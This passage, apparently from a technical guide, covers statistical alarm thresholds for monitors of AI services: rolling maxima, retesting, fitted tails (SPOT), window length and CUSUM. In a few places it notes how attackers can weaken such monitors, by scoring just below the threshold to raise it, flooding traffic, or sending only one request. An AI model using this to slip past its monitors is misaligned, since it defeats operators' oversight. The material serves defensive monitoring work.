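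With a rolling threshold, an unusually high or low maximum stays in use for at most n comparisons, so each operator gets one alarm per n + 1 scores on average.

Successive alarms are not quite independent, however. Suppose unit t has raised an alarm, and consider the unit j places later, where j is at most n. The score of unit t is still in the window, so the later unit must exceed it, and with it the n scores that unit t exceeded. The later unit has to be the highest of n + j + 1 scores in all, and its chance of an alarm is

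1 / (n + j + 1)

With n = 999, the chance of crossing the threshold is 1 in 1,001 for the next unit and falls to 1 in 1,999 for the last one that still has unit t in its window. It then returns to 1 in 1,000. While the score that raised the alarm is in the window, a new score must exceed it, and so must also exceed the older scores it beat, even those that have left the window. This makes the threshold harder to cross than the window's length suggests, for harmful units as well as harmless ones.

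False alarms from a rolling maximum are therefore spaced a little more evenly than independent events would be. For a million harmless units a day and n = 999, the daily count has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 20, compared with about 32 for independent alarms. With frozen thresholds, the count varies between operators with a standard deviation of about 1,000. If a rolling maximum raises 1,200 alarms in a day, the count is about ten standard deviations above the mean. Chance is a poor explanation for that, so the operator should look for drift, correlated scores or real attacks.

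A rolling threshold has a steadier alarm rate than a frozen one, but it also adapts to a gradual rise in real risk. An increase in alarms from a frozen threshold can reveal such a rise.

### Confirming an alarm with a second score

A rate of one in n + 1 is often too high, and longer windows are not always available. The problem is severe for groundwater regulators, since a new sample may take months to collect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009) for landfills and other regulated waste sites addresses it with retesting.

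When the measurements do not fit a convenient distribution, the guidance allows a site to use the highest of its *background* samples (those from uncontaminated wells) as a limit for later samples, which is a frozen threshold at the maximum. In one worked example, the highest of 18 background samples of the solvent trichloroethylene was 12 parts per billion. The last of the next four monthly samples from another well was 14, which counts as evidence of contamination. But the chance that four clean samples all stay at or below the limit is only 18/22, or 82%. The guidance warns that the alarm had nearly a one in five chance of being false, and that only more background data or a retest would improve this.

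In the simplest retest, a sample above the limit leads to a second one, and the well fails only if both exceed the limit. For clean samples, this requires the two highest of all n + 2 values to be the two new ones. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 equally likely pairs of positions for the two highest, so the probability is

2 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

| New scores that must all exceed the maximum | n = 20 | n = 999 |
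|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 0.43% | 1 in 500,500 |
| Three | 0.056% | about 1 in 167 million |

The chance that two new clean samples both exceed the limit is higher than the square of the single rate, because both face the same limit and, if it happens to be low, both are likely to exceed it. At n = 20, squaring gives 0.23%, about half the true figure. Once one clean sample has exceeded the limit, the chance that the next will too is 2/22, or 9.1%, rather than 4.8%. EPA also notes this correlation between successive comparisons and puts it at roughly 1/(n + 1), which is negligible for large windows.

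A retest greatly reduces the number of background samples needed when one background is used for many comparisons. Suppose a site makes 200 comparisons a year and wants at most a 10% chance of any false alarm. Without a retest, the chance of no false alarm is n/(n + 200), where n is the number of background samples, so the site needs at least 1,800 samples. With one retest, 62 are enough. For the AI service with a million harmless units a day and n = 999, one retest cuts false alarms from about 1,000 a day to about two.

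#### The cost in delay and missed attacks

A retest requires another scored unit from the same source. If the unit is a reply, the operator must either let the first suspicious reply through or hold it until the next one arrives. If the unit is an agent's task, the second score may come hours later. An attacker who needs only one conversation never provides a second score, so retesting suits repeated misuse by an account or a faulty agent better than a single dangerous request.

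Retesting also catches fewer real cases if nothing else changes. An attack that exceeds the threshold 80% of the time, independently at each attempt, exceeds it twice in a row only 64% of the time. In an example from the guidance, a well had successive mercury readings of 0.36, 0.41, 0.28, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.54, against a background maximum of 0.28. Five of the six readings exceed the maximum. Under a plan that fails a well only if three samples in a row exceed the maximum, the well passes because the third reading equals it.

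The remedy is to spend some of the saved false alarms on a lower threshold. Two new harmless scores both exceed the k-th highest of n with probability

k(k + 1) / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

At n = 999, the chance that two new harmless scores both exceed the 31st-highest recent score (k = 31) is just below one in a thousand. An operator can thus require two scores above that threshold and get about the same false alarm rate as with one score above the maximum. Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution and an attack raises them by three standard deviations. With thresholds at their typical levels, the one-score rule catches about 46% of attacks and the two-score rule about 76%, provided that the attacker sends two independent units. The monitor would have to follow up about 31,000 harmless units a day, which is easy if it only waits for the next score but burdensome if a person has to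 act. EPA reaches a similar conclusion in the mercury example, where a plan with up to three retests against the third-highest background value was one of the two with the best overall power to detect contamination.

With a rolling threshold, the monitor should keep the threshold from the first comparison until the retest is over. Otherwise the first high score enters the window, and the second has to exceed that score as well. An attack that scores about equally high each time would then exceed the threshold on the retest only about half the time.

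#### Why correlated scores weaken the retest

All these figures assume that the second score is drawn independently of the first. Let c be the probability that a harmless source exceeds the threshold again after doing so once. The rate of confirmed false alarms is then c/(n + 1). For independent scores and n = 999, c is about 0.2%. But if a user's legitimate work is security testing, the next task may look just as suspicious as the last. If c averages 50% across the sources that raise a first alarm, the service has about 500 confirmed false alarms a day instead of two. The retest removes only half of the initial false alarms, with the same delay.

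EPA keeps retests independent by spacing samples far enough apart for fresh groundwater to reach the well, so it considers no more than three retests practical. It also does not count repeated laboratory analyses of one sample as independent. An AI operator who sends the same reply to the same judge twice makes the mistake of treating repeated analyses as independent. The second score can reveal random variation in the judge, but it repeats any error that the judge makes consistently about that reply. Scoring a later unit from the same user is better, and scoring one from a different task is better still, though waiting for it gives a real attacker more time.

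## Using a high quantile or a fitted tail instead of the maximum

A rolling maximum depends on one score, so a single unusually high score can set the threshold too high. Suppose 999 harmless scores, all below 0.60, fill the window and an attack then scores 0.95. For the next 999 units, another attack has to score above 0.95 to raise an alarm. This happens whether or not the monitor caught the first attack.

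If attacks are common and arrive at random among harmless units, the problem is permanent. All the scores together are then exchangeable, so the overall alarm rate is 1/(n + 1) however many attacks there are. With n = 999 and attacks at 1% of traffic, a thousand units contain about ten attacks and raise about one alarm. Even a classifier that scores every attack above every harmless unit would catch only about one attack in ten.

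Keeping every score that triggers an alarm out of the window does not work with a rolling maximum. Only scores at or below the threshold would enter, so the threshold could never rise. It would fall each time the highest score left the window, and false alarms would become increasingly frequent. An operator can safely remove scores that a reviewer has confirmed as attacks, but the scores of unnoticed attacks would remain.

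### How many bad scores a lower rank tolerates

Using the k-th highest score as the threshold protects against up to k − 1 bad values. If the window contains b attacks that outscore everything harmless, the k-th highest score overall is the (k − b)-th highest harmless one. As long as b is below k, the threshold stays within the range of harmless scores, and a new harmless unit exceeds it with probability

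(k − b) / (n − b + 1)

With n = 999 and k = 5, this probability is 0.5% in a clean window and 0.1% in a window with four attacks. A fifth attack lifts the threshold to the lowest attack score.

Setting the threshold at the kth-highest score gives k times as many false alarms as using the maximum when the window contains no attacks. Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how many attacks the window usually contains. The following figures are for n = 999, with attacks making up 1% of traffic and a classifier that always scores them highest.

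| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 10% | almost none |
| 5th highest | 50% | 0.004% |
| 10th highest | 88% | 0.13% |
| 20th highest | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

In this example, k has to be well above the average of ten attacks per window before the monitor catches nearly all of them. An operator rarely knows that average, so a reasonable approach is to have people review a random sample of traffic, estimate the share of attacks from it, and set k with a wide margin.

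Using a lower-ranked score also makes the threshold steadier. As calculated earlier, the maximum of 999 scores gives an average false alarm rate of 0.1%, but the rate for a particular window can easily be between 0.005% and 0.3%. The tenth-highest of 9,999 independent scores requires a window ten times as long but gives the same average, with a rate between 0.054% and 0.157% for nine windows in ten.

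### Scores with a ceiling or few levels

A lower rank helps much less when scores have only a few levels. The judge from the earlier example gives 2% of harmless replies a 10 and 3% a 9, so a threshold set at the rolling maximum of 999 marks would almost never trigger an alarm.

Lowering the rank to k = 10 barely changes this, because the window usually holds about twenty 10s. With k = 30, the threshold is nearly always 9, so every 10 raises an alarm and the false alarm rate is about 2%. With k = 20, the rate averages about 1%, but only because the monitor alternates between periods when no alarm is possible and periods when every 10 raises one. No fixed threshold on the judge's marks gives a steady rate between 0% and 2%.

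The better solution is a finer score. The operator can average several independent judgements of the same reply, or average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A second monitor can also rank the replies that tie at 10. Breaking ties at random restores the expected alarm rate, but chance then decides which of the tied replies raise an alarm.

Since ties only lower the false alarm rate, they do not invalidate an upper limit on it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves such a limit for a threshold at a chosen quantile of m independent safe scores. If a share q of the safe scores may lie above the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the false alarm rate is at most

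q + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

With m = 1,000 safe scores and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, which is far too loose for a monitor with a 0.1% target. Reducing that term to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million safe scores. The limit is this loose partly because it covers every quantile at once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* points out that the proof does not cover missed attacks.

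### Fitting the tail of the scores

With only 10,000 scores, even the maximum is usually too low a threshold for a target of one false alarm in 100,000. An operator who cannot collect more has to estimate how quickly scores become rarer above the highest ones observed.

Extreme value theory offers a way to fit the tail. Its central theorem is that the maxima of many different distributions, suitably rescaled, approach the same small family of curves. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) likens this to the central limit theorem for averages. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the theory's use with Dutch sea dikes. After the flood of 1953, statisticians had to find a height that waves would almost never exceed, and they could not determine it from past waves alone.

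The version most common in monitoring is *peaks over threshold*. It uses only the highest scores and has four steps:

1. Choose a preliminary level t, for instance the 98% quantile of the n scores.
2. Collect the N scores above t and subtract t from each. These differences are the *excesses*.
3. Fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the excesses. This is a family of curves with a scale s, which sets how far the excesses spread, and a shape g, which sets how fast they die out.
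4. Choose the target probability q and calculate the alarm threshold z from the fitted curve.

The fitted curve gives the probability that an excess is larger than y as (1 + gy/s)^(−1/g). A score exceeds t with probability of about N/n, so the probability that it exceeds a higher value z is about

(N/n) × (1 + g(z − t)/s)^(−1/g)

Setting this equal to q and solving for z gives the threshold:

z = t + (s/g) × ((qn/N)^(−g) − 1)

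When g is 0, the curve is exponential and the formula becomes z = t + s × ln(N/(qn)). A positive g means a heavy tail, in which very high scores are more common than under an exponential curve. A negative g means the scores have an upper limit of t − s/g.

No simple formula gives the best g and s, so software searches for the pair that makes the observed excesses most probable. The operator still has to choose t. A higher t brings the excesses closer to the theoretical curve but leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimates less certain. Siffer and colleagues use the 98% quantile and consider the exact value unimportant as long as it is high enough and below the final threshold. *Extreme Binary Classification*, however, says that choosing how many top values to fit is not straightforward in practice.

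### An example of extrapolation

Suppose an operator has n = 10,000 scores between 0 and 1, of which N = 200 exceed t = 0.40, and the fitted scale is s = 0.05. The table gives the threshold for three target rates and four values of the shape parameter.

| Shape g | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
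| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.29 |

The shape makes little difference to a threshold that one in 1,000 scores exceeds. About ten of the 10,000 scores lie above that threshold, so the operator could have used the tenth-highest score and skipped the fit. At one in 100,000, the threshold depends heavily on the shape. A shape of 0 gives a threshold of 0.78, a shape of 0.1 gives 0.97, and a shape of 0.2 gives 1.29. Because the scores are probabilities, a monitor with a threshold of 1.29 would never raise an alarm.

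Underestimating the tail's shape parameter also causes problems. If the true shape is 0.1 but the operator assumes it is 0 and sets the threshold at 0.78, false alarms are about seven times as frequent as planned.

With 200 excesses, an estimated shape of 0.1 is compatible with a true shape of 0. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the fitted shape as roughly (1 + g)/√N, which is about 0.07 here. Telling apart two sets of scores whose shapes differ by 0.1 takes at least 1,570 excesses in each set, or about 31,400 scores per set if t is the 95% quantile.

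Zhou also reports a false result that looked convincing. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 excesses per condition, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter of its toxicity scores by 0.28. The fitted curves passed a standard test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.

The upper limit of 1 on scores causes a separate error. Zhou scored the replies of four open language models with Detoxify, a classifier that gives a probability of toxicity, and estimated shapes between 0.9 and 1.2 from the scores above the 95% quantile. In the example above, a shape of 0.9 would put the threshold at about 52. These estimates resulted from scores clustering near 1. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and fitted the top 1%, the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed the test.

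If a monitor reports probabilities, the operator should therefore fit the tail on the log-odds scale and convert the resulting threshold back to a probability. In the example, t = 0.40 becomes −0.41, and near that point a scale parameter of 0.05 becomes about 0.21. If the new fit gave shape parameters of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the thresholds would be 0.76, 0.88 and 0.96. Using log-odds keeps the threshold between 0 and 1, but it still depends heavily on the shape parameter, which the operator knows only roughly.

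### SPOT and DSPOT

Siffer and colleagues turned peaks over threshold into an algorithm for live data, called SPOT. It starts with about 1,000 unlabelled scores, from which it calculates a preliminary level t and an alarm threshold z. Each later score falls into one of three groups:

- *Normal*, at or below t. SPOT adds one to its count of scores and changes nothing else.
- *Peak*, above t but not above z. SPOT adds the excess to its list, fits the curve again and updates z.
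- *Alarm*, above z. SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of the fit.

Leaving out alarms does less harm here than with a rolling maximum, because new peaks below z can still raise the fitted threshold. It also keeps the most extreme attacks from raising the threshold, but attacks that score between t and z still enter the fit. In the worked example with the shape held at 0, ten undetected attacks that each score 0.75 raise the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.89. The threshold rises more gradually than with a maximum, but an attacker who stays just below z can still raise it so that later attacks with higher scores go undetected.

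The first threshold is also very unreliable if q is far below one in 1,000. The top 2% of 1,000 scores is only 20 excesses, so the estimated shape has a standard error of about 0.22.

In their first test, Siffer and colleagues ran SPOT on 15,000 independent values from a normal distribution with q = 0.001, and compared its threshold with the correct value of 3.09. They repeated this 100 times for each of five initial batch sizes, from 300 to 5,000. The average error shrank as data arrived and ended at about the same level for every batch size. However, even a threshold just 5% below 3.09 raises the false alarm rate by about two thirds.

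The second test used recorded internet traffic from two days in August 2012. The score was the share of packets in each 50-millisecond interval that were requests to open a connection, which rises when an attacker scans many machines. With q = 0.0001, SPOT found 86% of the malicious flows, with a false positive rate of just under 4%. That rate is almost 400 times q, but the two are not directly comparable because q applies to intervals, while the test counted every flow in a flagged interval.

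SPOT assumes the scores are independent and their distribution never changes. DSPOT, the version for drifting data, relaxes the second assumption. It subtracts from each score the average of the last d scores that raised no alarm, and applies SPOT to the differences. If scores have recently averaged 0.20 and a new one is 0.50, DSPOT tests 0.30. This corrects for a shift in the average, but not for a change in how widely scores spread around it.

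Siffer and colleagues saw this limit when they applied DSPOT to 15,801 satellite measurements of a magnetic field, after calibrating it on 2,000. The peaks were mostly upward early in the series and mostly downward later. DSPOT kept all the early peaks, so its upper threshold stayed too high. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, which would make the method more like a rolling window.

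In another trial, DSPOT flagged the fall in the French electricity company EDF's share price on the morning of a 2017 explosion at one of its nuclear plants. This is weak evidence because it is a single event, which the researchers chose because they already knew about it. The speed test is more useful. On a laptop, both algorithms took less than half a millisecond per score on average and stored about 2% of the scores. The software library libspot extends this work.

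*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso, 2026) applies SPOT to scores from industrial sensors and adds a multiplier for raising or lowering the threshold, though the multiplier stays at 1 in the paper's tests. The detection figures exclude the scores used to initialise SPOT, so they don't cover the period when it is least reliable.

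### What recent uses show

A fitted tail tends to do better than a plain quantile, but not by enough to solve the problem. Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *FourStat*, compared methods on series where some threshold would catch every anomaly with no false alarms, so any errors came from the choice of threshold. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies caught and equals 1 for a perfect result. Peaks over threshold, the fitted-tail method, scored between 0.29 and 0.68 across nine types of anomaly. It beat the quantile method on all nine, though on one type by only 0.01.

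In spacecraft telemetry, the actual false alarm rate can be far from the target. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) retrains its detector every month on data from two European Space Agency missions. The method fits a tail distribution to the top 2% of scores and sets the threshold for a target exceedance probability of 1%. If the tail has fewer than 30 scores or the fit fails, the method uses the ordinary 99% quantile.

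To prevent sudden jumps, the new threshold is 5% of the fitted value plus 95% of the previous threshold, and it may not change by more than 5% a month. Alcarria and colleagues say 1% is a target, "not a guaranteed false-positive rate". The detector flagged 2.3% of normal samples on one mission and 19.9% on the other.

The smoothing may be part of the reason, although the study does not test this. If the right threshold suddenly doubled and stayed there, a threshold smoothed this way would take 14 months to move halfway to the new value. A cap on changes protects against one bad fit, but it also keeps a bad threshold in place longer.

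*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) extrapolates much further. The study concerns a detector of hardware errors in matrix multiplication, the main calculation in running an AI model. The detector computes the sum of each row of the result in two ways and raises an alarm if the sums differ too much. Rounding makes them differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Khosla wanted fewer than one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so the target is fewer than about 2.44 false alarms per ten billion rows.

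An event that rare happens about once in four billion rows, and Khosla had about 80 million. Before examining the tail, Khosla planned to fit it from three preliminary levels and to call the result untrustworthy if the thresholds differed by more than a factor of two. One fit was impossible because the software had stored too few of the high values. The other two, from the 99% and 99.9% quantiles, gave thresholds of 3.14 and 3.34 millionths, which are 6% apart. Their implied upper limits for error-free rows differed by 23%.

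Khosla adopted a threshold of 3.14 millionths, which lies between the maxima of two error-free samples, 2.68 millionths in 500 multiplications and 3.25 millionths in 2,000. Khosla takes this as a sign that the threshold is not an artefact of either sample. But the maximum of 3.25 millionths exceeds the threshold, so it would be a false alarm. If the real false-alarm rate were one per million multiplications, the chance of a false alarm in 2,000 multiplications would be only about 0.2%. The threshold may therefore be too low, even though the two fits agree well.

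The detector also missed many of the errors it was meant to find. It caught 76% of single-bit errors in the part of a number that sets its magnitude, short of the 90% goal, and none of the 600 samples with errors in the least significant bits. A lower threshold would catch more of the magnitude errors but would also raise more false alarms.

Khosla's own audit found a programming error that can affect any threshold. Some faults produced non-finite results, and the comparison with the threshold wrongly raised no alarm for them. Log-odds scores can also be non-finite, since a probability rounded to exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. If such a score enters a window, the rolling maximum becomes infinite and no score can exceed it. The code should raise an alarm for the infinite score and store a large finite value in its place.

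### When to fit a tail

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". It calls for tests on separate data that allow for dependence between scores, uncertainty in the fit and differences between calibration and live use. Zhou's protocol adds two useful checks: at least 500 scores must exceed the preliminary level, and the fitted tail's shape parameter must change by less than 0.05 when that level moves up or down by two percentage points.

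Many chat services don't need to fit a tail. A service that scores a million units a day collects ten million scores in ten days, and setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest gives an average false alarm rate of one in 100,000. An operator with 300 completed agent tasks has too little data for a useful fit, because only six scores lie above the 98% quantile. That operator would do better to accept more first alarms and confirm them with a second score. A fitted tail is most useful between these extremes, where there are several hundred excesses and the target false alarm rate is only slightly lower than the sample can measure directly.

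## Choosing the window length

With a rolling maximum, the window length determines how many false alarms people have to review. An operator can therefore begin with an *alarm budget*, the average number of false alarms a day that reviewers can handle. Each harmless unit has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the maximum, as derived earlier, so N harmless units a day cause N/(n + 1) false alarms. A budget of A false alarms a day requires

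n ≥ N/A − 1

A service that handles a million harmless units a day and accepts five false alarms a day needs a window of 199,999 scores. An operator with 200 agent tasks a day who accepts one false alarm a week needs a window of 1,399.

A window of this minimum length covers about 1/A days, however busy the service is. That is 4.8 hours with a budget of five alarms a day, and a week with a budget of one alarm a week. After a launch, the monitor also can't raise its first alarm until that much time has passed.

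A 4.8-hour window also never covers a whole day. If people use the service differently in the evening, the operator will be comparing evening scores with a threshold set from afternoon scores. The operator can avoid this by lengthening the window and using a proportionally lower-ranked score as the threshold. The 35th-highest of 6,999,999 scores gives the same five false alarms a day as the highest of 199,999, and its window covers a full week.

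With the single retest described earlier, 631 past scores are enough to limit confirmed false alarms to five a day, but the monitor must automatically follow up about 1,600 first alarms a day.

### Counting in scores or in hours

A window can hold the last n scores or all the scores from the last few hours. The two are equivalent while traffic is steady. Suppose instead that 90% of the million daily units arrive during twelve daytime hours, and that day and night scores have the same distribution.

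If the window holds the last 199,999 scores, every unit has the same chance of a false alarm, so there are 4.5 false alarms during the day and 0.5 at night. If it holds the last 4.8 hours of scores, there are about 4.0 during the day and 1.8 at night. The total rises from 5 to 5.7 because traffic grows ninefold each morning while the window still holds the few scores from the night. In the first minutes of the day, false alarms arrive at almost two an hour, nine times the usual rate. A window measured in hours spreads the work more evenly, which helps if the same number of reviewers work day and night, but it requires some spare reviewing capacity for busy mornings.

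*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes a way to regulate the alarm rate directly. It comes from network security work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where thousands of detectors score traffic at once and nobody can tune each threshold by hand. Each detector fits a probability distribution to past events and gives each new event a p-value, the probability under that distribution of an event at least as unlikely. If the fitted distribution is right, at most a share β of events have p-values of β or less. An operator who wants M alerts from N scores therefore sets the p-value threshold to β = M/N. When traffic varies, the software sets β by dividing the desired number of alerts per minute by the number of scores in the previous minute.

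A test of this approach used simulated network traffic and 2,492 detectors, which produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. The target was at most one alert a minute on average. Two conventional cut-offs, 0.02 and 0.003, gave about 50 and 14 alerts a minute. A fixed cut-off of 0.000215, calculated from the total number of scores, gave 0.64 alerts a minute. A cut-off that adjusted to the traffic gave 0.43 and did not require knowing the total in advance. Because the target applies to the average, the monitor could still raise nearly 50 alerts in the minute when an attacker began scanning the network.

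Adjusting the cut-off to the traffic also reduced the share of alerts that pointed to attack traffic, from 86% with the fixed cut-off to 32%. Bridges and colleagues attribute the drop to how they built the data. They merged a recording of an attack with one of normal activity, which nearly doubled the traffic during the attack and so made the cut-off stricter. But real attacks can add traffic too, and Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can hide by flooding the system, which pushes the cut-off towards zero. They recommend a separate detector for traffic volume.

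On a second data set, from a real office network, a cut-off that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60. The detector had fitted a normal distribution to the most ordinary 85% of past data, so it badly underestimated how often unusual events occur. An operator can use such a mismatch as a warning that the model is wrong. A rolling quantile doesn't have this particular problem, because it relies on ranks instead of a fitted distribution.

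The two methods are easy to combine. An operator can keep a long window and change the rank k with the traffic, so that k/(n + 1) equals the desired alarms per hour divided by the units per hour. In the example with a week of scores and five false alarms a day, k would be 19 by day and 175 by night. This spreads false alarms evenly over the day and avoids the morning surge. However, daytime attackers face a higher threshold, and the operator still needs the protection against flooding.

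### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

Taking the maximum over a longer window raises the threshold, so a real attack needs a higher score to trigger the alarm. The chance of missing an attack because of this depends on how far the attack raises the scores.

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution and that the threshold lies z standard deviations above their mean, where a harmless score exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1). From some moment on, every score from the affected source is higher by d standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, each affected score exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − Φ(z − d). The mean wait is

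1 / (1 − Φ(z − d))

For n = 1,000, z is 3.09. If scores rise by one standard deviation, each has a 1.83% chance of exceeding the threshold, the same as a harmless score's chance of exceeding 2.09, so the mean wait is 55 scores. The waits in the table include the score that raises the alarm, so the lowest possible value is one.

| Window length | Rise of one standard deviation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
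| 100 | 11 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 23 | 4.2 |
| 199,999 | 3,160 | 128 | 13 |

Lengthening the window from 100 to 10,000 scores cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. The wait for an alarm roughly triples, from 1.3 scores to 4.2, when scores rise by three standard deviations, but it grows by a factor of 28 when they rise by only one. A longer window therefore adds little delay if attacks score far above normal traffic, but a lot if they score only a little above it.

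The wait in hours depends on how quickly the affected source produces scores. If all of the million-unit service's traffic shifts at once, 305 scores arrive in 26 seconds. For one agent that completes 20 tasks a day, they take 15 days.

These figures assume a threshold at exactly the right quantile, but the maximum varies from window to window, and the wait varies with it. For n = 1,000 and a rise of one standard deviation, the mean wait is between 25 and 510 scores for nine windows in ten. Using the tenth-highest of 9,999 scores narrows that range to between 39 and 86, with almost the same false alarm rate. The delay comes from the low false alarm rate rather than from the length of the window, so an operator who raises the window length n and the rank k together gets a steadier delay at about the same typical level.

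An operator can also set the required delay first and then minimize false alarms. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) considers this reverse problem. If a rise of two standard deviations must trigger an alarm within ten scores on average, the table's formula allows a window of at most about 1,900 scores. At a million units a day, that means more than 500 false alarms a day. If reviewers can handle only five, no window length meets both requirements, and the operator needs a better score, a retest or a different rule.

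### Adding up small excesses

A single threshold doesn't account for how close a score came to it, so ten moderately high scores in a row have no more effect than ten low ones. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead.

It first expresses each score as y(t), the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the harmless mean. It then computes

S(t) = max{0, S(t − 1) + y(t) − a}

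starting from S(0) = 0, and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. The constant a, called the allowance, pulls the sum down at every step, so harmless scores usually bring it back to zero. After a lasting rise of more than a, the sum tends to grow until it crosses the limit.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives an example with 15 simulated measurements that have a standard deviation of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven and about 56.5 afterwards. No measurement reaches the usual limit of 65, which is three standard deviations above the original mean. With a = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum is 0.14 after the seventh measurement. It then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing h and raising an alarm at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change.

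The chapter's table of mean waits allows a fair comparison between its CUSUM and a single threshold. The CUSUM averages 465 scores between false alarms, but it detects falls as well as rises. By symmetry, half the false alarms come from each side, so a version that detects only rises would average about 931. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026), a page of software documentation, also gives a formula linking the two versions. The middle column below gives the calculated waits for a single threshold with the same interval of 931, which corresponds to a window of 930.

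| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Single threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 | 38 |
| 1 | 52 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation five times sooner. It is slightly slower for a rise of three, because one or two high scores often don't take the sum past 5. The allowance determines which size of rise it detects best. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, an allowance of half the expected rise gives the shortest mean time to detect that rise among charts with the same interval between false alarms.

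#### The shortest achievable delay

How much better could any rule do? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave an answer for independent scores. Let γ be the mean number of scores between false alarms. Let I be the average evidence that one score provides for the change, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable the score is after the change than before it, and averaged over scores that arrive after the change. Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over all possible moments of change and all possible scores before it. As γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

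ln γ / I

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to one, and CUSUM achieves it.

For normally distributed scores that rise by d standard deviations, I is d²/2. If scores rise by one standard deviation, an efficient rule has a delay of about 2 ln γ, or 13.8 scores for γ = 1,000, 18.4 for 10,000 and 24.4 for 200,000. The single threshold takes 55, 305 and 3,160 scores for the same values of γ. Reducing false alarms tenfold adds fewer than five scores to the efficient rule's delay but makes the single threshold's delay several times as long.

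The formula describes the limit for large γ and omits a constant, so CUSUM's 10.4 scores at γ = 931 can be lower than the formula's 13.7. Lorden's result also assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) reviews four versions of the problem that share this assumption but differ in how they define delay and what they assume about when the change happens.

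#### What CUSUM needs in return

CUSUM requires the mean, spread and rough shape of the scores, while a rolling maximum uses only their order. If the operator underestimates the harmless mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, every harmless score adds that much extra to the sum, and the interval between false alarms falls from 931 scores to a little over 400. An error of this size is typical when the mean is estimated from 100 past scores. The operator therefore needs a fixed reference set of several thousand harmless scores, and has to renew it whenever the monitor changes.

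Heavy-tailed scores are another problem, since one outlier can push the sum past the limit. The operator can reduce this risk by replacing each score with the standard normal value at the same percentile, measured against the reference scores. If 2.5% of the reference scores are higher than a new score, y(t) becomes 1.96. With 999 reference scores, y(t) can't exceed about 3.1.

CUSUM also needs a separate sum for each account, because if one account out of thousands turns malicious, its scores barely affect a sum over all traffic. Separate sums don't use more of the alarm budget, since the number of false alarms still depends on the total number of units divided by γ. However, legitimate users whose work always looks suspicious will trigger alarms repeatedly, so they need a reference of their own.

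According to the textbook chapter, operators often run CUSUM and a single threshold together. Their false alarm rates nearly add up, so the two have to share the allowed false alarms. In the million-unit service, a rolling maximum of 249,999 scores would use four of the five daily false alarms and leave one for CUSUM. An exponentially weighted average of recent scores is a simpler compromise. In the chapter's table, one version has the same false alarm interval as the two-sided CUSUM and takes an average of 10.4 scores to detect a rise of one standard deviation and 2.4 to detect a rise of three.

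After a repair or a model update, the operator may want extra sensitivity in case the problem persists. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero provides this with only slightly more frequent false alarms. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it cuts the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 scores to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls from 465 scores to 430.

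### Windows that average the signal

Published advice on window length for AI monitors mostly concerns windows that average the recent signal, with the monitor comparing that average to a separately chosen threshold. The average moves only after new data outweigh the old data in the window. But when the threshold is a rolling maximum, the first affected score can raise an alarm, however long the window is.

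Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, measured how long an averaging window can take to reflect a change. They used 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, dating from July 2019 to June 2021, and compared each 30-day window with a reference period at the end of 2019. Their measure combines differences in the images, the accompanying data and the model's outputs. They set its alarm threshold separately, at 10.

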